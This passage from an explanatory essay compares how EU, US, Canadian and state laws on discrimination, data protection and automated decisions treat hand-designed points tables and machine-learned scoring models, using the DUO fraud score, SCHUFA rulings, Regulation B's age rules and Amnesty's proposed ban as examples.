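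The exclusion also gives organisations a reason to relabel or rebuild their scores. A lender could replace a decision tree's income bands with round numbers, have its analysts pick the inputs, and argue that it no longer uses AI. Its customers would get nearly the same scores. Some lenders might make these changes without trying to evade the Act, because round numbers are easier to explain and analysts may have good reasons to prefer them.

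An agency could train a model on its old fraud investigations, see that the model gives high scores to young people in certain courses, and have an official write a three-line points table that picks out mostly the same people. The official typed every number but based them on the model's results, so the rules arguably don't come "solely" from a human being. A regulator could make that argument only if it knew about the model. If the agency had deleted the model and kept no notes, the table would look like one that an official had written from experience.

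## Laws that apply to a decision whatever the technique

The AI Act may not cover a scoring table that an official copied from a deleted model, but other laws also apply to scores. A person singled out by the table could still complain of discrimination or a breach of data protection law without proving that machine learning was involved. These laws apply based on how a decision affects people. Some newer rules on automated decisions do too, though small differences in their definitions can determine whether they cover a hand-designed score.

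### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits any "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the organisation using it can justify it. Both a points table and a neural network's cut-off count as a criterion or practice. The directive covers work, education, social protection, housing and other goods and services.

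A justification has three parts. The organisation must have a legitimate aim, its method must serve that aim, and there must be no less harmful method available that would serve it as well. In the student example, catching fraud is a legitimate aim. In the first version, the official's rule found no more fraud than a lottery would, so it didn't serve that aim. In the last version, the same rule found 24 more frauds than a lottery, so a court would then have to ask whether the agency could have found those 24 without inspecting honest students in B at five times the rate of those in A.

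The test favours organisations that have evidence. A trained model usually comes with measured error rates that a lawyer can show to a judge, whereas DUO had nothing comparable. But error rates only measure how well a model predicts its label. If a model accurately predicts arrests, a court may still want to know whether it predicts crime.

A complainant first has to present facts that suggest a disadvantage, which is difficult without data on ethnic origin. It is also somewhat uncertain which groups a court will compare. Meding notes that EU judges have not settled whether the law recognises discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, called intersectional discrimination, as a separate form. The score in the earlier example flagged men, women, natives and migrants equally often, but migrant women twice as often as native women. A complainant who could compare only one characteristic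 at a time could not show that this score put migrant women at a disadvantage.

### Data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations in the EU use personal data. Its definition of profiling, which Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) quotes, covers "any form of automated processing of personal data" that evaluates aspects of a person, such as reliability or economic situation. This includes software that evaluates a person by adding up six hand-picked points.

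Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests *solely* on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. The organisation must still have safeguards, which in the contract and agreement cases include letting the person contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

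In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely closed a loophole that the word "solely" seemed to leave when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and weights secret. It argued that the lenders it supplied made the decisions.

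The EU Court of Justice held that when the credit agency SCHUFA calculates a score, that is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the score, since the agency would have made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked. The ruling depends on how much influence the score has, so it would apply equally if SCHUFA's staff had chosen the points by hand.

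In February 2025 the Court went further, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. The Court said a complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different facts would have changed the result might be. An agency can easily work this out from a points table, but with a random forest of 500 trees it would have to run the model again for each change.

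These rights offer limited protection against bias. Article 22 doesn't apply when an officer adds up points on paper and then decides. It also protects people individually, so an agency could explain every score, offer a human review to everyone who asked, and still inspect 6% of honest students in one group and 30% in another.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American disparate-impact law began with a case about job requirements written by people. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that these requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whatever the company intended, because they excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers and had no demonstrated connection to the work. In the 1960 census,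 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

Courts usually work through disparate-impact cases in three stages, according to Brookings. The complainant must first show that a procedure disproportionately harms a protected group. The defendant must then show that the procedure serves a legitimate business purpose. If the defendant succeeds, the complainant can still win by producing an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less harm.

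The last stage allows comparisons between techniques. A rejected applicant could argue that a five-line table would work as well as a company's trained model and exclude fewer women, or that a trained model would exclude fewer women than the company's table. A law that covers only one technique can't easily require an organisation to consider the other.

For the first stage, employers and regulators often use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a company hires 10% of white applicants, it should hire at least 8% of Black applicants. The result can depend on which outcome one counts. By the rough estimate given earlier, DUO rated 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of the rest. If one counts the students not rated high risk, the rates are 72% and 82%. DUO would pass, because 72% is 88%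 of 82%, even though students with a non-European background were about one and a half times as likely to be rated high risk.

Brookings points out that these laws cover both traditional statistics and machine learning. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to "all methods of credit evaluation", including a loan officer's judgement, according to the official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

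### What federal agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies have since largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change. That July, the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for it. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints that relied on it alone, and in December the Justice Department deleted it from its rules for organisations it funds. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts.

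The change that matters most for credit scores came in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims of disparate impact. It also removed the "effects test" that Regulation B, which implements the Act, had referred to since 1977. According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, the CFPB reasoned that the Act lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes, and that the old rule rested only on the Act's legislative history. Another firm, Husch Blackwell, reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

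The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a suit against the rule in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The agencies cannot repeal statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims in housing in 2015. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) therefore predicts that the CFPB's rule will have little effect on many home lenders and more on credit cards, car loans and personal loans, a group that would include a card application like Mrs Cherry's to Amoco.

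State laws also remain, though lenders are suing to block at least one. They argue that New Jersey's rule pushes them towards considering race in their decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same objection applies to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's improved scores. The lenders' argument is weaker where a company can reduce a disparity by dropping an input or choosing a better label.

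A law that forbids only intentional discrimination also applies whatever the technique, but in practice it may restrict trained models less. Venable, a law firm, reports that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intent. At St George's, an investigator could find the penalty for foreign names in the program and ask the program's author why it was there. A trained model that discriminates by proxy, as Prince and Schwarcz feared, may do so without anyone intending it.

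### Age under Regulation B

Regulation B also contains an old rule that does depend on how a lender built its scoring system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically". Such a system qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" only if its developers compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, built and tested the system by accepted statistical methods, and designed it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests. The lender must also retest it periodically.

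Any other system is "judgmental". This includes a loan officer's opinion and a points table written by a committee, even if a computer applies it mechanically. According to BankersOnline, a compliance site, lenders may use such a table, and the distinction matters only if they want to consider age.

A statistically sound system may give points for age, as long as it doesn't treat people aged 62 or over worse than the lender's experience justifies, or worse than the younger age group it favours most.

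| Age | Points from the data | Points the lender may use |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0 | 0 |
| 30–44 | 8 | 8 |
| 45–61 | 15 | 15 |
| 62 and over | 11 | 15 |

If the data suggested 18 points for the oldest group, the lender would have to give 18. A committee that wrote the same table from its own impressions could not use the first three lines. A judgmental system may count age only where it bears on something specific, such as whether an applicant will retire before the loan ends, or where it favours an applicant aged 62 or over.

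According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender can have an officer add a judgmental review to a sound scorecard, and the scorecard still counts as sound. The scorecard can then use age as a predictor, but the officer can't directly mark an applicant down for their age.

The AI Act and Regulation B both treat lenders differently when data shape their scores. The Act gives those lenders extra duties, while Regulation B gives them an extra permission if they can also prove that the score works. Regulation B treats an official's unsupported belief about age as the greater danger, an approach that would have been sensible for DUO's points. None of the three major changes that Husch Blackwell lists in the CFPB's 2026 rule affects these provisions on age.

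### Definitions in four places

A few words in how newer rules on automated decisions define their scope can determine whether an organisation that wrote its scoring points by hand has any duties under them.

**Canada.** The federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to its own departments. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and it lists rules-based systems alongside regression and neural networks. None of the other three places includes hand-designed scores as clearly. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before using a system, and must check for unintended bias. But the directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, so it appears not to cover the Custody Rating Scale, which federal prisons have used for decades.

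**California.** The state's privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. This includes a hand-designed score if a business relies on it to make the decision, but not if a person who understands the score reviews it with the other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader because they also cover computational processes that only help a person make a decision about a job. They define an algorithm as a set of rules or instructions that a computer follows, a definition that fits a points table.

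Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", including scores, whether or not the technology learns from data. The output must have more than a trivial influence on decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The bill replaced a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI before that law took effect.

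The technique does matter for one exception, however, because the law leaves out spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. If a lender's spreadsheet adds up hand-set points and a loan officer considers the total, the lender probably has no duties under the law. The lender probably would have duties if a web application did the same sum. A spreadsheet whose points came from a regression run last year is harder to classify, because the regression is no longer running.

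Another exception covers technology for fraud prevention, so the law might not apply to a private firm that used a formula like DUO's to look for fraud.

Colorado's new AI law drops the old duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Organisations must instead tell people that they use technology the law covers, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, let people correct wrong facts and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. They do not have to calculate how a score treats different groups. A victim of discrimination can still rely on the state's general anti-discrimination law, as Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* notes. It is therefore only partly right to describe the revision as a move from regulating technology to regulating outcomes, as PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines,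 Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) does.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI that could delay the law's starting date.

New York City's law on hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires a test for bias. An independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the employer must publish a summary. But the law covers only tools that derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The city's rules limit these terms to techniques in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. The law therefore doesn't cover a scoring table that recruiters wrote themselves. Whether it covers a regression on inputs that recruiters chose is arguable, because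 the computer sets the weights but doesn't pick the inputs.

| Rules | Who has to comply | Hand-designed table in software |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Most organisations | Yes, if it effectively decides |
| Canada | Federal departments | Yes |
| California, privacy | Larger businesses | Yes, if it decides without real human involvement |
| California, employment | Employers | Yes, even if it only helps |
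| Colorado | Organisations doing business in the state | Yes, with an exception for some spreadsheets |
| New York City | Employers and employment agencies | No |

If a clerk adds up the points on paper, probably none of these rules applies. Ordinary discrimination law still does.

California's privacy regulations and Colorado's law differ mostly in how much a score must influence a decision before they apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different". Suppose a large landlord's software scores tenants from 0 to 100, and a manager reads each file and sometimes overrules the score. Colorado's law would apply, but California's privacy regulations would not.

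### The case for ignoring technique

The simplest argument for such laws is that people suffer the same harm either way. A student whom DUO wrongly investigated was no better off because the points came from officials rather than from a model made of 500 decision trees. The disparities at DUO and in Rotterdam were similar in scale, which supports this argument.

Under a neutral law, an employer also gains nothing by replacing a fitted scoring table with a nearly identical hand-designed one. Suppose a New York employer uses a fitted table that selects 20% of men and 12% of women. An auditor would report that women's selection rate is 60% of men's, and the employer would have to publish that figure. If managers then replace the table with points they agree on in a meeting, and those points happen to be nearly the same, they will select nearly the same people and won't need an audit. Federal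 employment law would treat the two tables alike, though a rejected woman would first have to find out that the disparity existed.

Technology-neutral wording also tends to last longer. The law that Duke Power broke was passed in 1964 and needed no amendment to cover scoring software. Colorado dropped its first AI law before it took effect, though lobbying and cost had as much to do with that as the law's definition of the technology did. Lawmakers who define a technology have to keep revisiting the definition, and lenders have already spent years arguing about whether logistic regression counts as AI in Europe.

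### The case for treating learned models differently

Critics of technology-neutral laws worry about how much they cover. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that parts of Colorado's draft regulations go beyond the statute and that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. It wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, have asked the state for stronger rules.

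Breadth can also weaken enforcement. Baker Botts reports that Colorado budgeted $46,190 for the state's lawyers to enforce the law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. A law that covers thousands of scores won't deter many organisations if the state assigns less than one full-time person to enforce it.

A hypothetical agency has 300 written scores, ten trained models and enough staff for 40 thorough audits. If the law demands equal attention to all 310 systems, each will get about an eighth of an audit. If the law covers only trained models, the agency will audit those ten thoroughly and may leave the written scores unaudited. It could do better than either by auditing the 40 systems that can do the most harm to the most people, whatever their technique. The cost of auditing is therefore a much stronger reason to limit a law to serious decisions, as most of these laws already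 do, than to limit it to AI.

The better argument for special treatment of learned models is that they can fail in their own ways, such as copying biased labels or finding proxies that no one chose. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour without anyone deciding to change it. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so a test of the 2019 version might have been a poor guide to the 2020 version. A regulator might reasonably require records of the training data and a new test after each retraining, but neither requirement makes sense for a hand-designed scoring table, which is not trained.

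### Common duties with additions

These arguments are compatible. A law could set the same basic duties for every high-stakes score, such as measuring results by group, justifying any disparity and explaining decisions. It could then add duties that depend on how the score was made. For learned models, these would cover labels, training data and retraining.

Hand-designed scores also need new legal requirements, though proposals seldom mention them. A law could require a written reason for each scored item and a test of whether the points predict anything. Regulation B already does something like this for one input, by barring lenders from scoring age unless they have tested their systems.

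The EU has ended up with two layers of law on automated scores. Discrimination and data protection law apply to all of them, and the AI Act adds duties for those that count as AI. But regulators and courts mostly apply the general laws only after someone complains or an investigation begins. DUO was subject to both general laws for years, and its formula still ran until 2023. The AI Act's requirement to look for bias before using a system would have helped, but DUO's formula almost certainly does not count as AI under the Act.

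The cost of the common duties would depend less on technique than on whether an agency already knows which group each person belongs to.

### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International doesn't think better duties are enough, and in June 2026 it called on governments to prohibit systems used in law enforcement, social security or migration to assess how likely people are to break a law or rule. The ban would cover "data-driven or rule-based" systems, even if a human makes the final decision. Amnesty explains that people can write the rules in a rule-based system, so simple points tables are clearly included. Its reviewers added that people increasingly get language models to write such rules. Amnesty's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) also calls on governments to stop the development, production and sale of these systems.

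Amnesty's proposal would have made DUO's formula, Rotterdam's model and the Los Angeles points illegal. It seems that it would also have banned COMPAS and the two-line table for missed court dates. It would not ban credit scores, because Amnesty proposes only safeguards for other fields.

Amnesty's legal argument follows the test for indirect discrimination. Reducing fraud or crime can be a legitimate aim, but Amnesty reviewed 133 academic publications and concluded that risk profiles predict too poorly, and do too much harm, to be necessary or proportionate. It also argues that profiling treats people as suspects because they resemble past offenders, without evidence of anything they did, a problem that checking for bias can't fix.

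Amnesty's argument for a ban is strongest for systems like DUO's and Rotterdam's, which had little evidence of their value, and weaker for scores in general. Jung and colleagues estimated that using their court table could lead to the release of more defendants than judges released, with no more missed court dates. A ban would leave those decisions to judges, who varied widely. Amnesty says that human rights law raises the same problems when officials profile people without a computer, so it doesn't treat human judgement as the safe alternative. But its proposed ban is on systems, and it would be much harder to stop caseworkers from acting on hunches. Random checks would avoid both scoring systems and hunches, but would find fewer violations wherever a profile works.

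### Poverty as a protected characteristic

Discrimination laws protect people on listed grounds, such as ethnicity, sex, religion, disability and age, but most do not list poverty. Many scores disadvantage poor people because they use facts connected with having little money, such as unstable housing, missed payments, living in a cheap neighbourhood or taking a vocational course. Under these laws, a person harmed by such a score generally has to show that it also disadvantages an ethnic group or another protected group.

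Philipp Hacker and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius consider whether EU law should protect socio-economic status directly, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Hacker & Borgesius on Automated Poverty* (2026). Automated decisions prompted the question. One of their examples is a government that uses software to look for fraud among people on welfare rather than rich people who avoid tax. They give arguments on both sides, suggest how a ban on discrimination by socio-economic status could work, with exceptions, and apply their findings to discrimination law generally.

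A ban on discrimination by family income could make bias easier to prove. A student-finance agency may be forbidden to record students' ethnicity, but it often knows their parents' income, so it could quickly compare how often it flags richer and poorer students.

The exceptions would be hard to write, because some decisions are about money. A lender has to ask whether an applicant can afford the repayments, and a welfare office has to ask whether an applicant is poor. The same points table, marking people down for low income, might then be lawful for a mortgage and unlawful for a fraud check.
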